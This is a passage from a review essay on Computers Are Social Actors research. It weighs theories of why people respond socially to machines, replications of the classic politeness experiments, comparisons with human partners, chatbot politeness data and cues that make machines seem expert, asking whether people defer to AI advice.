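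The conclusion assumes that the instructions changed only who the source was. A participant could be vaguely aware that somebody wrote the program and still react differently when an experimenter says, rather strangely, that they are interacting with that person. The experiments also pose a problem for the broader media equation, because people responded differently to the same interaction when they believed a human was behind it. Treating a computer as a source in its own right therefore differs from treating it like a person.

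Advice from a chatbot has more possible sources, including the model, the company that runs it and the people whose writing it was trained on. Solomon and Wash (2014) argue in *Human-What Interaction?* that users can orient themselves to only some of the possible sources at a time. Someone might take advice about a job as the chatbot's own opinion, then think of the company once the reply mentions a recruitment service the company owns. If so, how far they defer could change within a single conversation.

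### Scripts learned for machines

Gambino and colleagues keep the idea that people respond to computers mindlessly, but argue that people have developed scripts for machines and now apply these as automatically as they applied human ones. In the early 1990s, few people had much experience of machines that talked, so they had only human scripts to fall back on. By 2016, more than 80% of American households had a computer, compared with less than 40% in 1997, and people were soon talking to voice assistants every day. A user who types "shorter" after reading a chatbot's reply, with no "thanks" or "could you", may be following a script for machines, so the rudeness doesn't mean that they stopped to think about what a chatbot is.

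Some studies that followed people over time support this. Gambino and colleagues cite one in which children's social responses to robots declined as the robots failed to meet their expectations, and another in which people did not trust a smartphone agent at first but came to trust it over two months. In a further study, people had the same scripted exchange with either a robot or a human. The robot left them feeling connected, while the human felt impersonal. If people applied the same social script to both, the two exchanges should have left similar impressions.

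The revision can explain results that contradict CASA, perhaps too easily, because researchers can credit a human script when people treat machines like people and a machine script when they don't. To avoid this, researchers would have to describe the machine scripts before running the experiment. Gambino and colleagues say that identifying these scripts is the next step and will probably take exploratory work as well as experiments.

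The theory doesn't imply that people will defer less to AI advice as they gain experience. One person's script for chatbots might be to ask, skim the answer and reword the question, while another's might be to ask and follow the answer. The second person defers heavily, but out of a habit formed with chatbots, so we could infer little from their behavior about how they treat human experts.

### Cues and thresholds

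Lombard and Xu keep the idea that people apply human social scripts to machines, and try to specify what triggers those scripts. The nine propositions of their Media Are Social Actors paradigm hold that more social cues produce stronger responses, but that the quality of the cues matters more than their number. A single human-sounding voice should therefore produce a stronger response than several weaker cues. People should respond mindlessly to a machine with many strong cues. When they respond just as socially to something with few cues, as drivers do when they name a beloved car, the response is more likely to be deliberate.

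The propositions don't make clear whether people would respond mindlessly or deliberately to a text-only chatbot, which is responsive but has no face or voice. Lombard and Xu also hold that responses differ from person to person. They cite research in which more experienced computer users responded more favorably to flattery, which one would not expect if experience replaced human scripts with machine ones.

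Lombard and Xu's propositions about voices and faces are testable, but other parts of their theory are harder to refute. Its first proposition is that every media technology has some potential to evoke a social response. Lombard and Xu also say that finding people who don't treat machines as humans would not refute it, since people treat children, strangers and friends differently while being social with all of them. They even see something social in working out how to use a hammer. If that counts, we can infer almost nothing about whether people defer to chatbots from the fact that they respond to them socially.

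The threshold model of social influence gives more weight to what people believe. Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed it in 2002 for research in virtual reality, where a person controls an *avatar* and a computer controls an *agent*. In their model, a figure influences people socially when their belief that a person controls it, combined with the realism of its behavior, passes a threshold. A crude avatar can pass because people know a person controls it, while an agent has to behave very realistically to make up for the lack of a person. The threshold is low for automatic reactions, such as flinching, and higher for deliberate ones. It also rises when the encounter matters more to the person.

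Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a pattern that fits the model. People did more to engage, appease or defer to an interviewer when told it was a human than when told it was a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund took this to mean that the computer did not merit equal social status. The old-brain account gives no good reason to expect a label to have this effect.

Chatbots have changed the model's practical implications more than the model itself. The programs of 2002 could not hold an open-ended conversation, so agents rarely behaved realistically enough to make up for the lack of a person. Current chatbots often do, at least in text. But deciding whether to change jobs is deliberate and personally important, and Blascovich's threshold is highest for such decisions. Under the model, someone could therefore thank a chatbot automatically and still give its career advice less weight than a human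 counselor's.

### The machine heuristic

In S. Shyam Sundar's account, being a machine can be an advantage for an advisor, whereas the theories discussed so far treat it as neutral at best. Sundar, Nass's partner in the experiments on source, describes a *machine heuristic*, the rule of thumb that machines are accurate, objective and free of human bias. When an interface makes plain that a machine produced some information, people may apply the rule and accept the information without examining it. The heuristic belongs to the same family of theories as the MAIN model, which covers modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, and HAII-TIME, which extends his later work to human-AI interaction. Sundar (2026) lists both among his theoretical contributions.

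This stereotype is a shortcut, as mindlessness is, but it is about machines rather than people, so some of its predictions are the opposite. Calling an advisor an AI could make people defer to it more than calling it a human expert would, and giving it a friendly name and a sense of humor could weaken the effect by making it seem less like a machine. Reeves and Nass mention good evidence that people answer questions on sensitive topics more truthfully when a computer asks than when a person does. This fits the stereotype idea better than their own, since people seem to treat the computer differently because it is not a person who might judge them.

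In the job example, the heuristic should matter most when the person wants neutrality and precision, such as when asking whether the salary is fair for the city. It should matter less when they ask whether the new team would be pleasant to work with, because impersonality is not an advantage there. It is also unclear whether people apply a stereotype that suits calculators to chatbots, which word the same answer differently from one day to the next and sometimes make things up. Users who have caught a chatbot inventing a source may apply a much less favorable rule of thumb about machines.

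### Names, memory and personality

Two proposals from 2026 concern features that the Stanford computers lacked. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) argue that six design choices lead people to stop classing an AI as a tool and see it as an "entity" instead: a name, an avatar, a place in the user's contacts, a personality modeled on a particular individual, membership of the user's group chats, and memory that lasts between conversations. Borges built an agent called Liv with all six and added it to group chats with his friends for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby, and told Liv so.

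Borges and Gill claim that these markers work independently of what the underlying model can do, and that the same model behind a generic web page produces no such attachment. This is hard to accept because they also cite the thousands of people who mourned when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which most had used through an ordinary chat window. Liv could also phone a restaurant and book a table, so it differed from a generic chatbot in what it did as well as in its name and avatar. Besides Borges's own experience, the evidence comes from 12 members of the group chats, whose answers he coded alone. Borges and Gill describe the evaluation as preliminary and call for controlled experiments.

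Even if they are right, an entity need not be an expert. Borges describes Liv as his assistant in private and as a "social participant" in the group. The friend with the baby photo treated Liv as someone who owed her a reaction, and people expect reactions from friends more than from consultants. Personalization may therefore make users more attached to an AI without leading them to give its judgments more weight.

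Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, focus more on memory. The CASA experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot that remembers its user adapts to them, so by the five-hundredth exchange the person is responding to a different chatbot from the one they used at the tenth, and they have helped to shape it. Fabes and colleagues propose a research framework and report no new data, but their point complicates any prediction about the effect of experience. If someone follows a chatbot's career advice more often in their second year of using it, they may have settled into a habit, the chatbot may give better advice because it has stored the fact that they hate commuting, or it may have adapted to what they like to hear.

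### Whether the theory reaches judgments

The desktop experiments mostly measured courtesy, liking and effort. Extending CASA to AI advice requires claiming that the same process also leads people to accept a machine's judgment about what to do.

There is a reasonable case that people will treat AI advice as an expert's. Generative AI has far more of the features that Nass thought triggered social responses. The Stanford tutor displayed prepared facts and praised itself, whereas a chatbot answers the person's own question, gives reasons and responds to objections. It also takes on roles that people used to fill. *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes people asking a chatbot about symptoms, contracts or retirement savings when, ten years earlier, they might have gone to a doctor, a lawyer or a financial advisor. If occupying a social role helps to call up the script for that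 role, then answering medical questions ought to call up some of the script for doctors. Reeves and Nass add that people are considered intelligent partly because they *appear* to think well, whatever the merits of their thinking, and a chatbot's fluent, reasoned answer gives the same appearance.

The paper on delegation reserves the term for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or independent thought. It says that most studies have measured only willingness or self-reported use. People may be asking chatbots questions they once asked doctors without treating the chatbots as doctors.

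One objection to extending the theory from courtesy to deference is that the stakes differ. Participants lost nothing by rating a computer slightly too generously, so they had no reason to stop and think, but someone who accepts the wrong job can lose years. If mindlessness depends on people not bothering to think, it should be weakest for the judgments that matter most. Defenders can reply that people facing hard decisions are often tired, and Reeves and Nass expect tired people to stop treating a machine as a tool. Both points are plausible, and together they imply the testable prediction that deference should depend on the stakes and on how much attention a person has to spare.

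Another difficulty is that people can learn scripts specific to machines. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years has had thousands of exchanges with it, but may have seen a career counselor only twice. Their script for dealing with a chatbot probably comes from their experience with chatbots rather than from the counselor.

The most serious objection is that people may defer to AI because it is often right. Accepting a reliable source's answer needs no social explanation, just as accepting a pocket calculator's answer needs none. This objection was weak in the 1990s, because the tutor's self-praise gave nobody a good reason to rate it more highly on one screen than on another. It is much stronger as of late 2026, because AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A programmer who accepts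 a model's fix without reading every line may be making a sensible bet, given that hundreds of earlier fixes worked. In fields like these, we would expect people to rely heavily on AI even if they did not respond to it socially.

Reliability explains people's acceptance of AI advice less well for judgments than for mathematics. Users can test a proof or a program and so learn how often the system is right, but someone who accepts a job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how the other choice would have gone. They may infer that a system so good at mathematics must also be good at career advice, but that goes well beyond the evidence they have. Reliability also cannot explain a response to cues that have no bearing on it. If people accept more of the same answers from the same system after it is given a face, its accuracy hasn't changed, so the social theories explain the difference better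 unless people had some reason to think the face was a sign of quality. Researchers can therefore test whether the social theories extend to AI advice, but they need to vary the cues while holding the advice constant.

### Testimony and authority

Philosophers who study testimony ask a parallel question, whether users are entitled to take a chatbot's statement as someone's word or only as evidence, like a thermometer reading.

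Richard Moran's *assurance view* supports treating a chatbot's output as something like a thermometer reading rather than as testimony, however conversational it sounds. Moran argues that when a person tells you something, they take responsibility for its truth, and this is part of your reason to believe them. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I'm confident this is right", but it has no standing to lose if the sentence is false. *The social consequences of AI delegation* makes a similar point about institutions. People can contest a doctor's or a lawyer's advice and hold the professional accountable for it, while an AI's advice may come with no professional responsibility or liability.

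Other philosophers focus on the words and how reliable they are. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils still seem to learn about evolution from the lesson. If listeners can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, a machine's lack of beliefs may not matter either. But the teacher is still a person who can answer for what they say, so the example doesn't refute Moran's point about responsibility. Some philosophers have proposed an intermediate category, *quasi-testimony*, for machine output that people use much as they use testimony although nobody is vouching for it.

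A system could meet Lange's standard for an epistemic authority whether or not it can give its word. So a user who wrongly feels that a chatbot has promised them something could still be right to defer to it.

None of this establishes how people respond, but it suggests looking at how they react when an answer turns out to be false. Someone who took the answer as testimony should feel let down and may want an apology, while someone who took it as an instrument reading should just trust the instrument less next time.

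### Predictions

Few of these theorists were writing about advice, so the predictions below extend their reasoning to it. The last row is the non-social alternative, in which people rely on a source to the extent that they believe it is accurate. Each prediction assumes that the advice stays the same when the label or the cues change. A single result will rarely show which explanation is right. For example, if people follow advice equally whether it comes from a human expert or an AI, they may be treating the two alike socially, or they may think the two are equally accurate.

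| Account | Label changes from human expert to AI | Social cues added | Users gain experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old brain | Little change | Deference rises with the first few cues, then levels off | Little change |
| Mindlessness | Little change, unless the label makes people stop and think | Deference rises if the cues suggest an expert's role | Little change while the script goes unexamined |
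| Programmer as source | Depends on the user's opinion of the makers | Little change | Depends on what users learn about the makers |
| Machine-specific scripts | Changes, in a direction set by the user's habits with AI | Smaller effect on practiced users | Human scripts give way to machine ones |
| Media Are Social Actors | No firm prediction | Social response rises, most of all with a voice or face | Varies from person to person |
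| Threshold model | Deference falls, less so if the AI behaves very realistically | Deference rises if the cues make behavior more realistic | No firm prediction |
| Machine heuristic | Deference rises where people want accuracy or neutrality | Deference falls if the AI seems less like a machine | Deference falls if users notice errors or bias |
| Belief in accuracy | Follows whichever source people think is more accurate | No change, unless the cues are informative | Follows the system's record, where users can check it |

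## Repeat experiments and comparisons with human partners

Theories of the social response to computers disagree about whether it should fade with experience. Researchers could test this by repeating the old experiments, but few have.

### The politeness experiment in 2022

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the Stanford researchers' published scripts. Students again rated a computer tutor that had praised its own teaching. Heyselaar used a current Dell machine because the original model was unavailable, and left out the group that gave its ratings on paper. Of the 132 participants, 74 rated the tutor on the computer that had taught them and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

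Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. In the original experiment, the averages were 5.6 for answers given on the computer being rated and 4.5 for answers given on another one. The new difference was -0.03 standard deviations, so the students were, if anything, very slightly harsher when they answered on the same computer. The spread of answers, which the Stanford group had also treated as a sign of politeness, was 2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 in the original.

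This experiment had more than six times as many people as the two original groups combined, so its failure to find an effect is stronger evidence than it would be in a small experiment. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the true difference is at most about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. There could still be a small politeness effect, but it would be far below the one and a half standard deviations that Nass and colleagues reported.

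### Whether novelty explains the change

Heyselaar's explanation is that CASA applies only to new technology. The Stanford students used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers and on its own performance would have been new to them. Other research shows that novelty wears off quickly. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who chatted with a "friend" chatbot for three weeks found it less likable and less believable each time.

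Heyselaar also sorts earlier studies of other devices by how new the device was. People responded socially to the devices Heyselaar counts as new at the time, which were a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, Amazon's Alexa, and a lost robot that asked for help in 2016. They did not respond socially to those Heyselaar counts as familiar, which were a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. This sorting is hard to accept, because few people talked to chatbots regularly in 2003, and most people in 2021 had never worked with a robot. If researchers decide which devices were new after seeing the results, they can make the explanation fit almost any result.

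The averages also don't fit well with Heyselaar's suggestion that novelty may have produced the very positive ratings in the original experiments. If it had, the ratings should have been lower in 2022, but students rated the computer that taught them about as highly as the Stanford students had. The rating given on the *other* computer did change, rising from 4.5 to 5.7. Comparisons of averages across countries and decades are unreliable, so these results don't refute the novelty explanation, but they don't support it.

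Heyselaar mentions another possibility that fits these numbers better. People now tend to assume that all devices are connected through the cloud, so participants may have thought the first computer could access what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. That would explain why both averages were close to the original "polite" one. A group that answered on paper might have helped to test this, since they wouldn't expect the computer to have access to their answers, although paper also changes how people answer.

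Heyselaar left out newer devices, such as chatbots and robots, because the aim was to repeat the original experiment and not to update it. The repeat therefore cannot show that novelty would have brought the politeness back. The participants also differed from the original ones in more than their familiarity with computers. They were students at a Dutch university, and their tutor taught them facts about American teenagers. In Nass's own experiment in Japan, people worked as hard for a second computer as for the one that had helped them, which shows that a change of country can alter a CASA result.

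So either the original effect was much smaller than it looked, it depended on conditions that no longer hold, or it now extends to any computer. Heyselaar's finding is strong evidence against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way automatically, whatever their experience. It is weaker evidence that chatbots will stop seeming social within a generation, which Heyselaar considers possible.

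### Earlier repeats and the effect of experience

Heyselaar describes the study as the first direct replication of the politeness experiment and says it shows "for the first time" that the CASA effect is short-lived. The second claim overlooks an earlier failed replication at the University of Utah. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012), Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues repeated parts of Fogg's experiment on returning favors and also suggested that people's growing familiarity with computers might have changed the result.

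In the Utah experiment, a computer offered students information for the Desert Survival Problem. The helpful version appeared to search a large database for 22 seconds, supplied relevant facts and gave the student a score of 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version searched for 2 seconds, supplied useless facts and gave a score of 13. The computer then asked for help with a database of colors, and students could rank as many sets of colors by brightness as they liked. Those who had used the helpful version did not do significantly more of this work, even though they had also received a flattering score.

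This failure is less convincing than Heyselaar's. Gerritsen and colleagues analyzed 54 people, who ranked an average of 11 sets as favors to the computer, with a standard deviation of about 11. With so much variation, people would have had to do about six more favors for the helpful computer for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers had also excluded seven people for doing unusually many favors, and these might have included the strongest reciprocators. Everyone helped the computer they had just used, so the experiment lacked the comparison with a second computer that had given Fogg and Nass their clearest result.

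Among the Utah students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer favors. This is a different problem for CASA, because agreeable people tend to return favors to other people and should have done more if they were treating the computer like a person. Students' self-reported familiarity with computers made no detectable difference.

Other evidence suggests that experience strengthens the social response. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, revisited the Stanford experiment in which calling a student and a computer the "blue team" had no effect. They thought the label had failed because there was no rival team, so they put 60 students at the University of Queensland in a room with two groups of computers and assigned some of the students to red or blue teams. Some teams included the computers and others only people. The students rated a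 passage of fiction and ranked desert survival items, saw the computer's answers, and could then revise their own.

Across all the students, the teams again had no significant effect. Johnson and Gardner then split the students by how experienced with computers they considered themselves. The less experienced half showed no effect. In the more experienced half, students who had a computer on their team thought less of its information and gave answers further from its suggestions. Johnson and Gardner had predicted that students, especially experienced ones, would feel closer to a computer on their team. They attributed the reversal to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider, and counted this as a social response.

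That interpretation is possible, but the effect appeared in only 28 people divided among three conditions, after the main analysis had found nothing. It was also in the opposite direction to the prediction. The earlier study in which experienced users responded more to flattery, which Johnson also led, is better support because its effect was in the direction CASA would predict. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practiced users work automatically, which makes them more likely to follow social cues without thinking.

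This idea is not quite the opposite of Heyselaar's, because Heyselaar compared two periods, while Johnson and Gardner compared people within one period, and a confident computer user in 2007 had never used a modern chatbot. But if familiarity weakens the response, the most practiced users in any period should respond least, and neither Johnson's studies nor the Utah data show that. It is still unclear whether experience makes people less social toward machines.

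### Why a human partner makes a harder test

Like the original experiments, these repeats never compared a computer with a human partner, so they could not have shown that people respond to a machine more weakly than to a person, or in a different way.

According to Johnson and Gardner, a fair comparison requires all participants to follow the same procedure, answer the same questions, and communicate through a computer, so that the groups differ only in whether they believe their partner is a person or a program. This is a demanding test of CASA because both groups see the same words, and therefore the same social cues. If the cues alone produce the response, what participants believe about their partner shouldn't matter.

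According to Johnson and Gardner, most experiments of this type found that people reacted in the same way to both partners but more strongly to one they believed was human. In Morkes, Kernal and Nass's experiment on humor, participants made as many jokes and rated a joking partner as equally funny and likable whether they believed it was a person or a computer. But those who believed it was a person laughed more, made more sociable comments and spent longer on the task. In Jettmar and Nass's experiment on being monitored, however, confident people did better when they thought a person was monitoring them and worse when they thought software was.

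### The same script, from a person or a program

In the most detailed comparison, *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 undergraduates discuss the Desert Survival Problem by typing messages to a partner. They told some students the partner was a computer program and others it was a student in the next room, but everyone received replies from the same table of scripted comments. Half got an assertive version that told them to put the flashlight higher, and half got a deferential one that asked whether the flashlight "should maybe be rated higher".

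Students who believed they were writing to a person put more into the conversation, as the averages show.

| Per student, on average | Told it was a program | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Words in each comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent on each comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Statements about the relationship, including hostile ones | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The last row covers compliments, references to agreement, personal disclosures, commands, concessions and insults. The pattern was clearest when the partner was bossy. Students who thought the partner was a person tried to influence it in return, and the assertive ones became sarcastic and hostile. Students who thought it was a program mostly ignored its tone.

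The fourfold difference may be somewhat inflated, because Shechtman and Horowitz counted features that had already been used to tell the two groups apart. Two coders who did not know what each student believed read the transcripts and guessed, with 79% accuracy, whether the student was addressing a person or a program. Shechtman and Horowitz built their categories from the features that the coders said had guided those guesses, then counted them in the same transcripts. The differences in length and time don't have this problem.

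The students still showed some social behavior toward the supposed program. They made few such statements, nearly three on average, but these included telling it that "we both agree" about the compass. The result contradicts the strong claim that people treat computers *just like* people, but is compatible with the weaker claim that they apply some social rules to computers.

Students rated the two partners as equally expert, but they conceded points and asked deferential questions more often when they thought the partner was human. A student might write "I should have put it a little higher, I know" to a person but silently consider the same suggestion from a program. The published analysis covers what students wrote, not how far they moved their final rankings, so it can't show whether they also followed the human's advice more. Students may concede a point to be polite, and they may take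 a program's advice without saying so.

In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave the partner power over the participant. Forty psychology students each had a mock job interview with a recorded voice that asked ten questions. The researchers distorted the voice so that it could pass for either a person on a poor internet connection or a speaking program, and told each student it was one or the other. Afterwards, the voice told the student whether they had got the job. A hidden camera recorded the whole session.

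Students smiled during about 13% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human, and during 8% when they thought it was a computer. They also kept talking to fill a silence after 47% of the questions with the supposed human and 28% with the supposed computer. Aharoni and Fridlund interpreted the smiles as messages to the interviewer rather than signs of happiness, because the students didn't report feeling happier with the supposed human.

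The claim that people deferred more to the human interviewer rests on these behaviors, but they show an effort to make a good impression, which is very different from accepting someone's judgment. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers planned to analyze seven behaviors and could use only two. Participants who were told the interviewer was human also tended to doubt it. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the interviewer's stated identity averaged 0.35 among those told it was a person and 0.90 among those told it was a computer. Such doubts would normally make a difference harder to find, so the true difference could be larger, but it is odd that so weak a belief had a clear effect.

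Whether the interviewer was a human or a computer made no detectable difference to how expert students thought it was, but students who got the job rated it as more expert. The ratings were middling for both interviewers, and the experiment was too small to detect modest differences, so it doesn't establish that people consider a computer's judgment equal to a person's. It does show that people may rate an advisor as competent because they liked its conclusion, which is a problem for any study that relies on such ratings.

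### The pooled evidence

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to an artificial agent and to a human in the same role. They included only studies in which the two performed equally well. Their meta-analysis statistically combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of the studies. In the selected results below, each difference is in standard deviations, and a negative number means a weaker or less favorable response to the agent.

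| Response | Average difference | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior, such as sharing money | -0.65 | -0.82 to -0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | -0.38 | -0.48 to -0.27 | 8 |
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally (agency) | -0.71 | -1.16 to -0.25 | 11 |
| Holding the partner responsible | -0.51 | -0.72 to -0.30 | 12 |
| Rating the partner as competent | -0.46 | -0.61 to -0.30 | 23 |
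| Rating the partner as likable | -0.35 | -0.54 to -0.16 | 28 |
| Saying that they trust the partner | -0.11 | -0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Behaving as if they trust the partner | -0.02 | -0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Adapting to the partner, including taking advice | -0.00 | -0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |

People were clearly less generous to agents and felt less moral concern about them. This is the strongest evidence against the view that media equal real life, though it is sensible to share less money with a program, which has no use for it. But people were about as willing to rely on an agent or take a risk on it as they were with a human, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average difference. The evidence on *stated* trust is less clear, and people may report slightly less trust in agents.

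People rated agents as less competent than humans but relied on them just as much. This may be partly because different studies measured competence and reliance. The competence gap also depended heavily on the kind of agent. It was 0.67 standard deviations for physical agents such as robots but only 0.23 for virtual ones, and there was no significant gap when the agent and the human looked alike. A text chatbot is more like the virtual agents, so the overall figure probably overstates the gap in perceived competence between a chatbot and a human who typed the same words.

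The results also depended on whether people interacted with the agent or only read about an encounter with it. When participants read a description, they rated the agent 0.71 standard deviations worse than a human on qualities such as empathy and rapport, but there was no significant difference when they interacted with it in real time.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents as useful partners about as much as they value human ones, but don't value agents for their own sake. This lack of moral concern need not make people rely less on an agent's expert advice. The finding doesn't explain why people rely on agents, since the agents performed as well as the humans and people may have judged them on performance alone.

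Very little of this evidence can concern generative AI, because the studies appeared between 2003 and 2024 and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Zhou and colleagues also define an agent by its role rather than its technology, so their review includes simple rule-based programs and machines operated by a hidden experimenter. Of the 17 studies on qualities such as empathy and rapport, eight used a hidden operator, five described the agent in a text, and only four used a machine that ran by itself. The averages therefore don't measure how people respond to a current chatbot.

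### How people write to chatbots

Conversation records provide more recent evidence, at least about manners. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026. An AI model classified the user's tone as blunt (terse commands or bare requests) in 81.5% of the conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%.

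If people followed the script for consulting a doctor or a lawyer when they used a chatbot, many more of them would probably say "please" and "thank you". Their manners look more like those of someone using a search engine. But Shao and colleagues did not compare these messages with messages between people, and coworkers who know each other well also send bare requests. The boundary between "blunt" and "neutral" is also unclear, and the researchers checked each of their classifications by hand on only ten conversations from another dataset. Most importantly, "deferential" here describes an apologetic tone, so a user who types "which offer should I take" and then follows the chatbot's recommendation would count as blunt.

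People also seem to have become less polite to chatbots. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests containing a politeness marker fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. All the messages came from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, and many more kinds of people were using ChatGPT by 2025, so the decline doesn't show that any individual became less polite.

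In 2023, when ChatGPT was still very new, about five requests in six contained no politeness marker. If novelty were enough to make people polite to a machine, we would expect more of them to include one, though again there is no matching figure for requests between people.

Šekrst and Karlić take the decline to mean that people treat the system as an instrument, but their largest finding complicates this interpretation. The share of task requests that named the action the user wanted fell from 63% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. Instead of "translate this to English", people would write "to English", or paste in an essay and leave the chatbot to work out that they wanted comments. Such messages are curt, but like messages between people, they depend on the reader to understand what the writer means. Users may be dropping courtesies while relying more on the chatbot's understanding.

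The best evidence from a direct comparison with human partners comes from *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), an experiment with 1,684 participants. According to *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), people became less polite as a session went on, and did so faster with an AI than with a human. Giving the AI a humanlike avatar slowed the decline. The avatar's effect fits the idea that social cues support a social response, but the decline also suggests that people bring their ordinary manners to a chatbot and then gradually drop them.

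Records of everyday conversations show a less consistent pattern. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users said "please" more often after their first message and then less often, while thanks became more frequent up to the fourth turn. The study suggests that people begin as if they were using a search engine and then become more conversational. But people often say thanks when they have what they want and are about to leave, so its frequency partly reflects when conversations end. Whether politeness seems to fade therefore depends on which words researchers count and which users are still in the conversation at each turn.

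In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) measured how closely each message resembled the previous one in vocabulary, style and emotion, which is broader than politeness. They analyzed 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. The resemblance dropped early in both kinds of conversation, then leveled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT. However, most of the fall came from ChatGPT's messages. On the users' side, the resemblance decreased in 52% of conversations and increased in 48%. The human pairs were also chatting about assigned topics, while the ChatGPT users mostly wanted something done. The study is therefore weak evidence that users themselves grow more distant.

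No one appears to have published a direct repeat of a classic CASA experiment with a large language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, cites CASA as a foundation for work on politeness, but the studies it discusses concern whether models are polite to users and whether polite requests get better answers. The politeness experiment would be easy to adapt. A chatbot could advise people on a decision and then ask some of them to rate it in the same conversation, while the others rated it on a separate form that they knew would not be shown to the chatbot. A third group, with a human advisor who typed the same advice, would show whether people were as polite to the chatbot as to a person.

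## Experiments on cues that make a machine seem expert

People's politeness toward a chatbot tells us little about whether they consider it an expert. Researchers study that more directly by giving a machine an expertise cue, a feature that suggests knowledge or competence, while keeping its output the same.

### Specialist televisions and specialist shops

The CASA experiment closest to this question, described by Reeves and Nass, used television sets. Every participant watched two tapes, one of news stories and one of segments from four comedies, including *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*. The news stories covered business fraud, a wounded police officer, a book on suicide and the closing of a military medical center. Half the participants watched both tapes on a set labeled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a set labeled "News Television" and the comedies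 on another labeled "Entertainment Television".

Viewers of the specialist news set found the news more interesting, important, informative and disturbing than did viewers who watched the same news on the general set. Comedies seemed more relaxing and somewhat funnier on the specialist comedy set. Viewers also thought the specialist sets had a clearer picture and better color. The Stanford University News Service attributed the result to a social norm that someone who does many things seems less competent than someone who does one. Nass and Moon later classed it as a *premature cognitive commitment*, which means accepting information when first encountering it and not reconsidering it later. On this account, viewers accepted the label when they sat down and never considered whether it could affect a news report.

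The experiment is useful because the label could not change what people watched. But some of the ratings have little to do with expertise. People can find a comedy funnier without thinking its source is more expert. The word "news" may simply lead people to notice what is newslike in a story, just as a novel may seem more frightening on a shelf marked "horror". The ratings of the picture also suggest that the label created a generally good impression, which then influenced people's answers to whatever the researchers asked about.

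Dourish suspected that the experiment revealed more about American broadcast television than about responses to technology. A later study, *Switching channels* (Leshner, Reeves and Nass, 1998), looked at channels directly by attributing news stories to either specialist news channels or general ones. Viewers again gave the specialist channels higher ratings for identical news. This is less surprising than the result with the television sets, because a channel that shows only news may well have more reporters, so viewers have some reason to expect better coverage from it.

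In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, Koh and Sundar asked whether shoppers would trust wine recommendations more from a specialist site, such as wine.com, than from a general one, such as costco.com. According to DNA India's *Specialisation helps 'build trust among Web users'*, 124 undergraduates shopped for wine using websites, recommendation software and computers labelled as either specialist or general, and they trusted the specialist version of each more. A shop that sells only wine probably does know more about wine, so it is sensible to trust its website. But a label on the computer doesn't affect who chose the wines, so trust in the computer is better evidence that people were responding to the cue itself.

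### Voices and accents

The gender of a computer's voice can affect how knowledgeable it seems about a subject. In a 1997 study by Nass, Moon and Nancy Green, 40 people used talking computers whose only hint of gender was the voice. A tutor computer with a male or female voice taught them facts about computers and technology and about love and relationships, and another computer then praised the tutor's work. Participants thought the female-voiced tutor was more informative about relationships and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one. They also found praise more convincing when it came from a male-voiced computer. Afterwards, they all said that the voice made no difference and that stereotyping a computer by gender would be ludicrous.

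The researchers had not misled anyone about where the voices came from, so participants had no reason to imagine a woman who knew about relationships. The result fits well with the idea that people follow social scripts mindlessly. It is also more specific than the television result, because a generally favorable impression of one voice would have raised its ratings on both subjects.

Jones and Zellou repeated the main part of the experiment in 2024 with modern voices (*Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*). Eighty-five undergraduates in California used an app called "TutorBot". It spoke ten facts on each of the original two subjects, in a male voice for one subject and a female voice for the other, while the words appeared on the screen. The students then took a memory test and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability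 from 0 to 100. The gender of the voice had no significant effect on any of these.

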